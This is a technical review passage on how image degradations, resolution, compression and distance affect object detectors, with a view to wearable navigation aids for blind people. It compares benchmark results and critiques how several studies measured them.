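In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) show that severity levels are not units of measurement, although researchers often treat them that way when they write that a detector withstands "motion blur at severity 3". Their benchmark, COCO-Degradation, applies 59 degradations at five levels to COCO's 5,000 validation photographs. Nineteen of the degradations come from robustness benchmarks like COCO-C, 24 from research on how people judge image quality, and 16 from simulations of camera and system faults.

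They measured the damage at each level with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares a degraded image with its original pixel by pixel. A lower PSNR means more damage, and a drop of 6 decibels means the typical pixel error has doubled. In their tables, 50 decibels means no measurable change.

| Degradation and source | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
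| Gaussian blur, robustness benchmark | 27.5 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 21.9 | 20.8 |
| Gaussian blur, image-quality research | 50.0 | 35.6 | 27.4 | 24.2 | 21.3 |
| Motion blur, robustness benchmark | 23.8 | 21.8 | 20.2 | 19.1 | 18.5 |
| Motion blur, image-quality research | 50.0 | 32.4 | 27.7 | 25.8 | 23.8 |

By this measure, the strongest motion blur in the image-quality set does only as much damage as the weakest in the robustness benchmark. The levels differ because image-quality researchers choose ones that look evenly spaced to people, starting from barely visible, while robustness researchers choose ones that will make a model fail.

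Becker and colleagues mainly tested YOLOv10-m and checked the results with YOLOv9, YOLO11 and the transformer-based RT-DETR. At the same nominal level, degradations from robustness benchmarks generally reduced accuracy more than those from image-quality research. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports the same difference between the two sources. It also reports that accuracy declined steadily as severity rose, with a similar pattern in all four types of detector. Some simulated camera faults instead caused abrupt failures, which a test that only increases blur or noise gradually would not reveal.

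A few measurements look like software errors. Five of the 24 image-quality degradations, including impulse noise, have a PSNR of 50 at every level, so they apparently left the images unchanged. JPEG compression from the same source has a PSNR of 4.9 at level 1 and 0.5 at level 5. A PSNR of 0.5 implies a typical error of about 95% of the full brightness range, which no JPEG encoder produces from an ordinary photograph. The robustness benchmark's version of JPEG stays between 24 and 28. An average over all 59 degradations would therefore mix useful tests with some that leave the image unchanged and some that destroy it.

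PSNR makes two versions of the same degradation comparable, but it doesn't predict how much accuracy a detector will lose. At level 5 of the robustness benchmark, extra brightness has a PSNR of 9.4 and JPEG compression has 24.4, so brightness damages the image far more by this measure. Yet YOLO-World kept 91% of its AP under extra brightness and only 27% under JPEG compression. Becker and colleagues treat PSNR as a description of the image, not a measure of difficulty.

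### Small objects and crowded scenes

Even on clean COCO photographs, detectors score far lower on small objects than on large ones. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 versions of six open-vocabulary detectors and found that degradation widens this gap. The degradations were motion blur, simulated air turbulence and pixelation. Pixelation shrinks an image and then enlarges it to its original size. Each severity level halves the width and height again, so level 3 shrinks the image to an eighth of its original width before enlarging it. Like distance, pixelation removes fine detail from an object, but the object still covers the same number of pixels.

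Under pixelation, the detectors kept a larger share of their clean-image accuracy on objects of at least 96 × 96 pixels than on objects of at most 32 × 32. They were very robust when an image contained one object, but their robustness fell above three objects and levelled off at around ten. They often drew one large box around a whole group. Overlap between objects made almost no difference, which is surprising because a partly hidden object has less detail to lose.

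Crowded photographs usually contain smaller objects, so some of the apparent effect of the number of objects may be due to their size. Either way, a busy pavement with people at various distances is close to the worst case for object detection.

The choice of test photographs can hide this weakness. About 10% of the objects in ODinW-13, a group of 13 small datasets, are small, compared with 42% in COCO, and half of its images contain a single object. At pixelation level 4, detectors kept about 60% of their accuracy on ODinW-13, nearly twice the share they kept on COCO. Testing a wearable device on close-up photographs of single objects would similarly make it look better than it is.

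Pathak and colleagues also mentioned the degradation in the text prompt, for example by describing a low-resolution cityscape, but this made hardly any difference. A wearer therefore can't expect to make up for a poor image by wording a request more carefully.

### Large models, small models and input size

Pixelation hurt some detectors in *Robust Onion* much more than others. The jointly trained version of GLEE-Pro fell from 61.96 to 52.82 mAP, while YOLO-World-L fell from 45.4 to 10.1. The table shows the share of clean-image mAP that six models kept under each degradation.

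| Detector | Clean mAP | Pixelation | Motion blur | Turbulence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLEE-Pro | 62.0 | 85% | 75% | 52% |
| GLEE-Plus | 60.4 | 69% | 73% | 54% |
| GLEE-Lite | 55.0 | 52% | 59% | 27% |
| GLIP-T | 46.6 | 56% | 63% | 39% |
| YOLO-World-L | 45.4 | 22% | 60% | 32% |
| YOLO-World-S | 37.5 | 14% | 54% | 18% |

GLEE's joint training included COCO photographs, but this doesn't explain its robustness. An earlier version of GLEE-Pro, trained without them, kept 88% under pixelation.

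Input size is a more serious problem for the comparison. The YOLO-World models take images 640 pixels wide, and an eighth of that is 80 pixels. If a photograph is enlarged to 1,280 pixels for another detector before it is pixelated, an eighth is 160 pixels, and that detector keeps more of the original detail at the same severity level. At least some photographs seem to have been enlarged first. Pathak and colleagues remark that an image reduced to an eighth can still measure 256 × 256 pixels, and they show a COCO photograph at 888 × 924 pixels, although COCO's own files are at most 640 pixels on the longer side.

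The other columns support the suspicion. GLIP-T beats YOLO-World-L by 34 percentage points under pixelation, but by only 3 under motion blur and 7 under turbulence. GLEE-Pro is 16 points ahead of GLEE-Plus under pixelation and about level with it under the other two. The pixelation test favours certain models, most likely because of input size, although the design of the filters may also play a part. The gap between 85% and 22% is therefore not a reliable measure of how much more robust a large model is.

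The YOLO-World models allow a fairer comparison because they all take 640-pixel images. The small model still kept a smaller share of its clean score than the large one under every degradation: 14% against 22%, 54% against 60%, and 18% against 32%. Niżeniec and colleagues' results are consistent with this. A model small enough to run on glasses is therefore likely to start with a lower clean score and lose a larger share of it, though the extra loss may be only a few percentage points under motion blur.

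Pathak and colleagues attribute most of the difference in robustness to the backbone. Models with similar backbones were about equally robust, even when the rest of their design and their training data differed. They used this finding to develop an efficient training method, discussed later with the other remedies. GLEE-Pro's backbone has 303 million parameters, far too many for glasses to run quickly on a small battery.

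A device could send its frames to a large model on a server, but it would have to compress them first, and JPEG compression reduced YOLO-World's AP by almost three-quarters compared with clean images. Whether the larger model would still perform better depends on the connection and the compression setting, so a designer should compare the two complete systems rather than just the two models.

### Rain and darkness

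In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested detectors that search for missing people in drone photographs. They simulated nine conditions, including smoke, rain and low light, at three levels each. For each detector, they chose the confidence threshold that worked best on clean images and kept it fixed, as the maker of a device would have to. This is closer to real use than a score averaged over all confidence thresholds.

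Recall on SARD, a collection of staged rescue scenes with 1,097 people in the test images, was as follows:

| Condition | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | YOLO11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.879 | 0.888 | 0.891 |
| Heaviest rain | 0.778 | 0.840 | 0.855 |
| 33% of the light | 0.419 | 0.260 | 0.184 |
| 13% of the light | 0.077 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| 4.5% of the light | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The heaviest rain reduced recall by at most 11% of its value on clean images, while the lowest light reduced it to zero. Lowering the confidence threshold would not have helped in that light, because mAP, which covers every threshold, also fell to almost zero. Vinaykumar and Kamasani describe the lowest light level as a dim dusk, so the test did not cover total darkness.

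The reassuring result for rain doesn't hold in the other collection, HERIDAL, which has larger photographs taken from higher up. Recall under the same nominal rain was only between 0.003 and 0.056. This is probably because the simulated streaks and motion blur get longer as the photograph gets larger. The strongest blur is 100 pixels long in HERIDAL and 16 in SARD. Most people cover a similar number of pixels in both collections, so the blur is several times longer relative to a person in HERIDAL. As expected from the optics, the effect of blur depends on its length relative to the object's size, so a robustness score for blur or rain is meaningless without the size of the objects.

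Measuring recall at a fixed threshold also shows losses that mAP understates. In medium rain on HERIDAL, RT-DETR kept 60% of its clean mAP but only 27% of its clean recall. It still detected many of the objects, but with confidence below the threshold. A wearable device with a fixed threshold would also discard such detections.

In most failures, the detector missed people and gave no sign of it. The boxes it still drew were generally on the right person. Vinaykumar and Kamasani worry that a drone operator can't tell an empty scene from one in which the detector has failed. A sighted operator can at least see that the picture is dark, but a blind wearer may get no warning. Unlike the other kinds of degradation, glare also caused false alarms. With the strongest simulated glare on SARD, Faster R-CNN's false detections rose from 33 to 655, nearly half of everything it reported.

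Darkness was much less harmful in other tests. Niżeniec and colleagues darkened COCO photographs to between 10% and 50% of their original brightness, and the detectors still performed fairly well. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on daytime driving images and tested it on real night-time images, where it kept 72% of its daytime accuracy.

Noise is the most likely reason for the disagreement. Niżeniec and colleagues only scaled down the pixel values, which leaves every edge in place. *AegisBench* also adds the random noise that a sensor produces when few photons reach it. The study didn't test darkness and noise separately, so this explanation is unproven, but it fits the physics of dim light and the severe effect of noise on COCO. The night driving images show roads lit by headlights and often street lamps.

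Vinaykumar and Kamasani also tested YOLO11 on 300 real night photographs from drones, and it found 2 of the 759 people in them. The photographs show cities instead of rescue scenes, and there was no daytime comparison, so the detector might have done badly on them in daylight too. For a pedestrian, a well-lit shopping street is probably closer to the night driving test, and an unlit park path is probably closer to *AegisBench*.

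### How closely the simulations match a real camera

Adding one flaw at a time is the best way to find out what each flaw does, but in photographs taken by blind people, flaws often occur together. At dusk, a worn camera may produce a dark, noisy, blurred image that is then compressed. A detector's score on such an image can't be predicted just by adding or multiplying its scores for each flaw. Compression may remove some of the noise, for example, or noise may hide what little detail blur has left. The order of the flaws also matters, as the resizing experiment showed.

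Simulations also tend to degrade the whole picture in the same way. COCO-C adds fog without regard to each object's distance, whereas real fog hides a distant cyclist long before a nearby one. Foggy Cityscapes is more realistic because it calculates the fog from the depth of the scene. Faster R-CNN kept 83% of its accuracy on Foggy Cityscapes in light fog, 69% in medium fog and 51% in dense fog. YOLO-World kept 88% in COCO-C's fog. The models and photographs differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but uniform fog probably understates how hard it is to detect distant objects. The same applies to uniform defocus, because defocus in a real camera depends on distance.

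Comparisons with real weather give mixed support to the simulations. Michaelis and colleagues found that real snow reduced accuracy on driving images to 85% of the clear-weather score, while real rain left it at 99%. They caution that many of the "rainy" images show only wet roads. They also found that a training method that helped with simulated degradations helped in real snow and at night, which suggests that simulated and real degradations have something in common.

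Pathak and colleagues chose turbulence and motion blur because these shift a detector's internal features in ways that resemble the shifts in real driving images under overcast skies, snow or rain. This is a sensible way to choose a simulation, but it can't confirm that the loss of accuracy would be the same, because the driving images have no clean versions of the same scenes for comparison.

For a wearable device, the most useful simulation would start with frames from the device's own camera, match the blur to how fast wearers turn their heads, and add the noise before the software shrinks the image. COCO photographs can't supply any of this, or the distances needed to calculate a detection range.

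## Two street-scene studies that varied resolution, compression and distance

Two studies from New York University measured how far away a detector can find people in street scenes, with navigation for blind people in mind. For *Network-Aware 5G Edge Computing for Object Detection*, Yuan, Azzino and colleagues (2021) filmed New York's streets from a backpack made for blind users. Hao and colleagues (2022), an overlapping team, used larger public collections of street photographs and their own detector.

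Both teams used YOLOv5, which is now several generations old, so a current detector should score higher. The effects of resolution, compression and distance on accuracy are more likely to still apply to current detectors, and newer tests support some of these findings.

### Filming from a backpack strap

The backpack, VIS4ION, has a camera on one shoulder strap and a small computer inside. It warns the wearer through a headset and a vibrating waist strap. The computer could keep up only with low-resolution video, so Yuan and colleagues wanted to know how much more a detector would find if the backpack sent larger frames to a server. (The university owns a related patent, and two of the authors hold shares in the company that licenses it.)

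They wore the backpack themselves and recorded nine videos, 43 minutes in total, at 2,208 × 1,242 pixels (2.2K). They then drew boxes by hand on every 30th frame, or about 1,290 frames. Because these frames are only two seconds apart, the same pedestrian often appears in several of them, so the 9,783 person labels cover far fewer individuals.

Next, they shrank the videos to three smaller sizes, compressed every version at a range of quantization parameters (QPs), and ran a small pretrained version of YOLOv5 on the results. The computing load grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of pixels, so the detector seems to have received each frame at its stated size, whereas many other systems first shrink frames to 640 pixels.

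Yuan and colleagues labelled 15 kinds of object but scored 11 classes. They merged two kinds of traffic light and left out benches, stop signs and dining tables because the detector did so badly on them. Leaving these out raises the average score, and a blind pedestrian might walk into a bench. The average is also weighted by the number of examples in each class, so it mostly reflects people (45% of examples) and cars (25%). Kerbs, steps and poles weren't labelled.

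For each video size, the table shows the bit rate (data per second) above which detection stopped improving, and the accuracy at that bit rate. Recall is measured at 80% precision.

| Video size | Bit rate, Mbps | Weighted mAP, 11 classes | AP, people | Recall, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 672 × 378 | 9.3 | 36.6 | 44.3 | 0.48 |
| 1,280 × 720 (720P) | 18.0 | 50.3 | 60.3 | 0.68 |
| 1,920 × 1,080 (1080P) | 26.0 | 54.0 | 66.1 | 0.74 |
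| 2,208 × 1,242 (2.2K) | 30.1 | 54.6 | 67.3 | 0.75 |

An average frame contains between seven and eight people. The detector finds about two more of them in 1080P video than in the smallest video, with the same share of false alarms. Increasing the resolution from 1080P to 2.2K adds almost nothing. Even at its best, the detector misses a quarter of the people.

### Why the largest frames did worse up close

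Yuan and colleagues also scored the detector separately on standing people at different distances. It did very well on people close to the camera, even in the smallest video. Its accuracy dropped as people got farther away, quickly in the smallest video and more slowly in larger ones. The detector was clearly more accurate on 2.2K video than on 1080P only beyond 21 m, and at short distances it did worse on 2.2K than on the smaller sizes.

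They attribute this to the detector's training on images close in size to the smallest video. In a 2.2K frame, a person 1.7 m tall and 2 m away is 938 pixels tall, taller than an entire 640-pixel training image. The same person exceeds that height at any distance under about 2.9 m. In the smallest video, the person at 2 m is 286 pixels tall, a size that appeared many times in the training images.

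The extra pixels help at long range because the detector has too few without them. At 21 m, a person is 78 pixels tall in 1080P and 89 in 2.2K. At 5 m, a person is already 326 pixels tall in 1080P, and another 15% gives the detector no new information.

If a maker upgrades a wearable's camera and feeds the larger frames to a detector trained on small ones, the device may detect a few more people down the street but miss some who are almost within reach, where detection matters most.

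### A detector that adapts to the size of the image

Hao and colleagues designed RA-YOLO (resolution-adaptive YOLO) to accept images of very different sizes without resizing them. It is a YOLOv5 that uses three grids for images less than 810 pixels high, four for images up to 1,620 pixels and five for taller images. It trains on one image at a time and adjusts only the layers used for that image.

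The test images came from three collections. TJU has street photographs, most of them over 2,000 pixels in each direction, EuroCity has frames of 1,920 × 1,024 pixels, and BDD has compressed frames of 1,280 × 720. Hao and colleagues scored two classes, pedestrians and riders. The rider's box includes the bicycle in TJU but covers only the person in the other two. This inconsistency lowers the scores for riders, and therefore the mAP.

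| Test images | mAP, RA-YOLO | mAP, five grids always | Time, RA-YOLO | Time, five grids always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD (low resolution) | 48.0 | 48.5 | 8.8 ms | 12.1 ms |
| EuroCity (medium) | 74.9 | 75.2 | 19.1 ms | 22.5 ms |
| TJU (high) | 77.7 | 77.5 | 80.6 ms | 81.0 ms |

Skipping grids cuts the time for small images by about a quarter and lowers accuracy by half a point. On the largest images, RA-YOLO uses all five grids, so it saves no time. These times are for a powerful server card, and even on that card a high-resolution image takes nine times as long as a small one.

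The BDD result also helps to explain why five grids work better than three on low-resolution images, where large objects are rare. RA-YOLO uses only three of its grids on these images, yet it scored 2.3 points more than an ordinary three-grid YOLOv5 with practically the same computing load, so extra layers can't explain the gain. Hao and colleagues suspect that the ordinary version gets worse at detecting small people because its three grids must also detect the enormous ones in TJU. In RA-YOLO, the two coarser grids can detect the enormous people, so the three finest don't have to.

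It is unknown whether RA-YOLO fixes the close-range losses in 2.2K video. The only distance data came from EuroCity, whose frames are less than half as tall as many of TJU's and never trigger the fifth grid.

### Fewer pixels or coarser pixels

A wireless connection limits how much data a device can send each second. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) reports that when a car sent lightly compressed camera frames over a 5G network, 29% of them took longer than 100 ms to arrive, compared with 0.5% when it used H.265 compression. To send frames over a slow connection, a device can lower their resolution or compress them more by raising the QP.

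Yuan and colleagues found a different best choice for each range of bit rates, assuming 30 frames a second:

| Available bit rate | Best video size |
|---|---|
| Below 0.35 Mbps | 672 × 378, but too inaccurate to be usable |
| 0.35 to 6 Mbps | 720P |
| 6 to 26.2 Mbps | 1080P |
| Above 26.2 Mbps | 2.2K, by a small margin |

At 6 Mbps, each frame gets about 25 kilobytes on average, and 1080P already performs as well as 720P. Higher visual quality doesn't always mean better detection. In two frames from the study, both from videos of about 10 Mbps, the detector missed objects in the smaller frame that it found in the 1080P frame. Yet the smaller frame, at QP 10, had a PSNR of 45 decibels, compared with 36 for the 1080P frame, at QP 28. PSNR compares a compressed frame with an original of the same size, so it doesn't measure the detail lost in shrinking.

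Hao and colleagues got a similar result with still images. When they shrank the TJU photographs to a quarter of their width and height, mAP fell from 77.7 to 58.2. This drop is a fairer measure of the effect of resolution than the gap between TJU and BDD, because the scenes and labels stay the same.

Compression did much less harm at first. The encoder, BPG, works like H.265 on single images, and each increase of 6 in QP doubles the size of its rounding steps. On TJU, accuracy began to decline gradually at a QP of 24 to 28 and fell quickly only above 34. On EuroCity, the decline began at about 16 and became steep above 28. In both collections, file sizes had halved before accuracy began to fall.

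For TJU, keeping the full resolution and compressing harder therefore worked better for files of at least 0.1 megabytes. For smaller files, halving the width and height gave better results. Full resolution probably worked better for the larger files because the coarse rounding in compression first removes faint patterns, such as the weave of a coat, and leaves strong outlines. Shrinking removes fine detail from the whole picture, including the outline of a distant person.

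Other studies found roughly similar limits, though the exact QP varies. *On Intra Video Coding and In-loop Filtering for Neural Object Detection Networks* (2022) tested two detectors of the older R-CNN family and found no significant loss below a QP of 17 and a steady decline above it. That limit is close to the 16 for EuroCity. In *HIMMEL* (2026), a vision-language model that answered questions about videos kept its accuracy up to a QP of about 34. *UAV-Based Human Body Detector Selection and Fusion for Geolocated Saliency Map Generation* (2024) reports that detectors of people in drone video performed almost as well when the bit rate fell to 2.5 Mbps, or even 1 Mbps.

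JPEG compression damaged the images much more in COCO-C, which may help explain why YOLO-World lost almost three-quarters of its AP there. The compressed COCO-C images have a PSNR of 24 to 28 decibels, so the typical pixel error is two and a half to four times as large as in Yuan and colleagues' 1080P frame. COCO photographs are also small, so each object has fewer pixels.

Object size matters a good deal. In *Spend the Bits Where the Tiny Objects Are*, Qi, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran YOLOv8m on drone photographs and looked separately at objects that covered less than 16 × 16 pixels. Compression to about 0.2 bits per pixel cut the AP for these objects almost in half, from an already very low 8.7 to 4.6. A standing person becomes that small at about 55 m in Yuan and colleagues' 1080P video, and at 19 m in their smallest video.

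An average over all objects therefore understates how much compression reduces detection at the edge of a detector's range. Hao and colleagues ran their distance test only on uncompressed images. They expected similar results up to a QP of 20, well below the 28 at which EuroCity's average began to fall quickly. How much range a wearer would lose at a QP of 30 is unknown.

Their scoring was also lenient, accepting any box with an IoU of at least 0.5. *On Intra Video Coding* found that encoder differences mattered more for the strict version of mAP, which suggests that compression loosens boxes before it makes them disappear. Loose boxes are a problem for glasses that estimate distance from box width, as Hammady and Kumari's do.

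Training on compressed images helped only a little. Hao and colleagues trained RA-YOLO on another 9,000 images with QPs from 34 to 51, and mAP rose by about one point. Results on lightly compressed images also improved. The researchers suspect that the extra training made the detector more tolerant of darkness and motion blur, but they didn't test this. O'Byrne, Sugrue and colleagues studied the same problem in surveillance video in *Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems* (2022). Their company, Kinesense, reports a gain of up to 1% in F1 score from such training in its summary, *how video compression affects object detection in surveillance systems* (2024).

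### Measured ranges and the pixel rule

If a detector needs a fixed number of pixels on the target, its range should grow in proportion to the focal length in pixels. We can check this with Yuan and colleagues' data. For their detection range, they required a recall of at least 0.9 for standing people and a precision of at least 0.83. We calculated the focal lengths below from their camera's horizontal field of view, which is about 90 degrees.

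| Video size | Focal length, pixels | Measured range | Height of a 1.7 m person at that range | Range predicted from 1080P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 672 × 378 | 336 | 6 m | 95 pixels | 4.2 m |
| 720P | 640 | 9 m | 121 pixels | 8 m |
| 1080P | 960 | 12 m | 136 pixels | 12 m |

Range increased with resolution, but by less than the rule predicts. Almost three times as many pixels across only doubled the range, and the smallest video had a range of 6 m, compared with a predicted range of about 4 m.

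Rounding may account for part of this. All the distances Yuan and colleagues report are multiples of 3 m, which suggests they sorted people into groups 3 m wide. If so, recall could have crossed the threshold anywhere between about 10.5 and 13.5 m at 1080P, and between about 4.5 and 7.5 m in the smallest video. The rule would then predict 3.7 to 4.7 m for the smallest video, based on the 1080P range, which just overlaps with the measured range.

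The training images probably matter as well. The detector was trained on frames about as large as the smallest video, so it could detect a 95-pixel person more easily there than in a much bigger frame. Distance also does more than make a person look smaller. When the wearer turns, the blur is twice as wide relative to a person at 12 m as to one at 6 m, and there is more room for somebody else to block the camera's view of the farther person.

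All three heights in the table are well above the 30 pixels that Chauhan and colleagues measured for their robots. With a threshold of 30, the rule would give 54 m at 1080P instead of 12 m. The two thresholds measure different things. Chauhan and colleagues tested whether a second model could tell which of the objects reported by their detector were real. The second model did no better than chance below 20 pixels and was reliable by 30. Their test didn't count people the detector had missed, whereas Yuan and colleagues required their detector to find nine people out of ten. For a warning device, about 100 to 140 pixels is the safer planning figure, at least with a detector of that generation.

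Hao and colleagues' result departs from the rule in the opposite direction. They sorted EuroCity's pedestrians by distance into eight 10 m bands and measured recall in each. To compare the two image sizes fairly, they set a confidence threshold for each that gave an overall precision of 0.82. At full size, the detector even found a person 63.8 m away whom the researchers could hardly make out.

With thresholds of 0.77 for recall and 0.8 for precision, they put the detection range at 40 m for images of 1,024 lines and 10 m for images of 720 lines. The larger images have 1.42 times as many lines, so the rule predicts a range of 40 ÷ 1.42 = 28 m for the smaller ones. Cutting the number of lines by about 30% apparently reduced the range by 75%.

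It is unclear which images they compared. They report the range for 720 lines, but in describing the method they call the reduced images "down2", which would mean 512 lines. The rule doesn't fit the result even for 512 lines, because it gives 20 m, twice the reported range.

### How a small loss of recall becomes a large loss of range

A detection range depends on where a recall curve crosses a threshold. If the curve is nearly flat, a slight downward shift moves the crossing a long way. The following numbers are invented, but they reproduce the reported ranges. Suppose recall on the full-size images falls steadily from 0.87 beside the camera to 0.77 at 40 m. The middle column is calculated as if shrinking an image only made people smaller, and the last column as if it also lowered recall by 6.5 percentage points at every distance for some other reason.

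| Distance | 1,024 lines | 720 lines, smaller people only | 720 lines, with the extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 20 m | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 30 m | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 40 m | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Range at a recall of 0.77 | 40 m | 28 m | 10 m |
| Range at a recall of 0.70 | 68 m | 48 m | 30 m |

The extra loss means that the detector misses between six and seven more people in every hundred, which is worth avoiding but much less serious than losing three-quarters of the detection range. With a recall threshold of 0.70, the same two curves would give ranges of 68 and 30 m, a drop of a little over twofold instead of fourfold.

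A flat curve alone can't explain the departure from the rule, because the middle column fits the rule exactly. Something other than size must also have lowered recall on the smaller images. One possible cause is that RA-YOLO uses four grids at 1,024 lines and three at 720, so the test changed the network along with the image. The 10 m groups also add some rounding, so the true crossings could lie from 35 to 45 m and from 5 to 15 m, which allows a ratio as low as 2.3.

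The full curve of recall against distance is much more useful to a designer than a single range. It would show whether a wearer whose device uses the smaller images gets almost no warning of people beyond 10 m, or nearly as much as with the larger images.

### How far to trust the distances

Yuan and colleagues' two-lens camera could estimate depth only up to 20 m, and not very accurately. They therefore trained a small network to infer a person's distance from the width and height of the box around them. They trained it first on KITTI, a collection of driving images with measured distances, then corrected it for their own camera using recordings of people at known distances.

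This means that distance in the study is little more than box size. A child counts as an adult farther away, and so does an adult whose legs are hidden behind a parked car. So the study can't show whether distance harms detection in any way other than by making people appear smaller.

They also had to separate standing people from seated ones, so they kept only boxes at least twice as tall as they were wide. An adult visible only from the waist up has a box of perhaps 0.85 by 0.5 m, which fails this test. The 12 m range therefore applies to people in nearly full view and is probably optimistic for a crowded pavement.

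EuroCity's distances have a firmer basis, but they don't cover everyone in the collection. TU Delft's *ECP2.5D* describes how laser measurements supplied distances for 136,000 people, a large part of the collection's "reasonable" subset. In pedestrian benchmarks, that label usually excludes people who are very small or mostly hidden. If Hao and colleagues used these distances, their count left out many of the distant pedestrians who are hardest to detect, which would make recall at 40 m look better than it is and the curve look flatter.

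Yuan and colleagues' 12 m and Hao and colleagues' 40 m come from frames of almost the same height, but they can't be compared directly. Yuan and colleagues required a recall of 0.9, and Hao and colleagues 0.77. RA-YOLO had also trained on other EuroCity images, while Yuan and colleagues' detector had not trained on images of the streets where it was tested. And as Braun, Krebs and Flohr (2018) explain in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, a moving vehicle carried EuroCity's camera through 31 cities, so the camera didn't swing with each step or turn with a wearer's shoulders. The 12 m is therefore the better guide for a wearable device.

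### Later tests with newer detectors

In *5G Edge Vision* (2023), Azzino, Mezzavilla and colleagues from the New York group gave VIS4ION a newer detector, a version of YOLOv7 made for larger images. They kept the earlier rule of lowering the resolution when the bit rate falls below a threshold, but didn't repeat the distance test. They recorded a one-minute walk from their lab to the kitchen, past a few office chairs, and sent the video over a connection of varying speed. The detector reported more objects per frame when the video adapted to the connection than when it stayed at 20 Mbps, but this count doesn't show how many of the reported objects were really there.

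A test with YOLOv8 gives clearer evidence that resolution still matters. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) used recordings of pedestrians filmed from above. In a quick trial on four frames per scene, no model made more than five detections per scene with the default 640-pixel input. With a 1,280-pixel input, YOLOv8m-Pose found 43% of the people in one scene and 26% in another. In one frame from the second scene, it found 8 of 18 people.

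Pedestrians look quite different from above, so these percentages don't apply to a worn camera. The improvement is still striking, especially for such old recordings. If they are no more than about 720 pixels wide, as was common for video of that age, enlarging them to 1,280 pixels added no real detail. The detector would have improved only because each person covered more cells of its grids. A wearable device could get the same benefit by enlarging the frames it already records, which would take about four times as much computing.

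## Other tests with objects at known distances

The New York teams measured detection ranges only for people in street scenes, and only with YOLOv5. Other researchers have tested detectors on construction sites, computer-rendered figures and a hiker filmed from a drone. Accuracy usually falls with distance in these tests too, but the distance at which it starts to fall varies a lot. One detector, however, did far better on a walker 117 m away than on one 9 m away.

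### Construction sites from 2 to 10 m

In *Robust Computer-Vision based Construction Site Detection for Assistive-Technology Applications* (2025), Feng, Hamilton-Fletcher and colleagues tested a later version of the VIS4ION backpack at seven construction sites in New York. Volunteers wearing it stopped at marked points 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 m from each site, along lines at six angles, which gave 42 frames per distance. The system combined the open-vocabulary detector YOLO-World with a detector for scaffolding poles and a text reader. A frame counted as a success if the system classified it as showing a construction site.

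Across all sites, detection succeeded in every frame at 2 and 4 m, in 95% at 6 m, in 83% at 8 m and in 64% at 10 m. It did not decline with distance at sites marked by cones, barrels or temporary walls, but at the site with barricades it failed at 10 m from four of the six angles. The text reader worked only within 4 m.

Barricades are usually bigger than cones, so a shortage of pixels is unlikely to be the main reason. Feng and colleagues point out that cones and barrels were well represented in YOLO-World's training data. Shape probably matters too, because a flat barricade seen at 75 degrees shows only a quarter of its width, while a cone looks the same from every side.

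These results come from good images, because the volunteers stood still and the researchers picked the first clear frame at each point. Every frame also contained a construction site, so a system that always answered "construction site" would have scored 100%. The test therefore could not show how often the system reports a construction site where there is none. Such false alarms are more likely at low confidence thresholds, and the threshold for some walls was as low as 0.005.

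### People by day and by night

In *SynDORBench*, Yee, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models a simpler yes-or-no question, whether a person was visible in an image. They rendered the images, so they knew every distance exactly. Each image shows one person in a desert, in a field or on a wharf, as a 1080p security camera would record them from 5.4, 10.8 or 23 m away. The distances correspond to pixel densities midway between the DORI levels used for surveillance cameras. An upright person 1.7 m tall would be about 319, 159 and 74 pixels tall at the three distances, respectively.

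The test covered 16 open VLMs with up to 8 billion parameters, the commercial GPT-4o-mini, and YOLO11x, the largest YOLO11 detector. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of these models. "Night vision" means that software brightened the night images, removed noise and raised the contrast.

| Model | Day, 5.4 m | Day, 10.8 m | Day, 23 m | Night, 5.4 m | Night, 23 m | Night vision, 5.4 m | Night vision, 23 m |
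|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11x | 95 | 85 | 53 | 63 | 47 | 64 | 50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99 | 96 | 74 | 69 | 60 | 80 | 75 |
| InternVL3-8B | 100 | 99 | 80 | 72 | 62 | 84 | 73 |
| InternVL3-1B | 100 | 100 | 95 | 78 | 72 | 85 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100 | 100 | 94 | 81 | 76 | 77 | 71 |

The detector's performance dropped the most with distance. If it ran at the usual input width of 640 pixels, the person at 23 m was only about 25 pixels tall in its input. Larger VLMs weren't reliably better. At 23 m, the InternVL3 model with 1 billion parameters did better than the one with 8 billion.

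Some of the highest scores mean little, because every daytime image seems to contain a visible person and a model can get 100% by always answering "yes". Gemma-3-4b scored 100% at 23 m by day, but at night its macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores for "yes" and "no") was only 0.49 to 0.57. Always answering "yes" at night would have scored up to 0.5. Qwen's lead over the detector is more convincing, because at 23 m at night it hardly ever reported a person whom humans couldn't see.

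### Do darkness and distance add up?

Distance and darkness together reduce plain accuracy by less than the sum of their separate effects. YOLO11x loses 42 percentage points from distance alone, 32 from darkness alone, and 48 from both together.

This is misleading, because the correct answers change in the dark. Yee and colleagues had people judge whether they could make out the person in each of 2,000 images, and trained a classifier to label the rest. If the person couldn't be made out, the correct answer became "no". One small model answered "no" to almost everything at night, and its scores imply that "no" is correct for about 7% of the night images at 5.4 m and about 33% at 23 m. A model that always answers "no" at night therefore gets about a third of the images at 23 m right.

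Recall avoids this problem, because it counts only the people whom a human could make out. Accuracy and macro-F1 together are enough to estimate it:

| Model | Recall, day, 5.4 m | Day, 23 m | Night, 5.4 m | Night, 23 m | Night, 23 m, if the two losses simply added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11x | 95% | 53% | 60% | 21% | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 74% | 67% | 41% | 42% |
| InternVL3-8B | 100% | 80% | 71% | 44% | 50% |
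| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100% | 94% | 80% | 64% | 74% |

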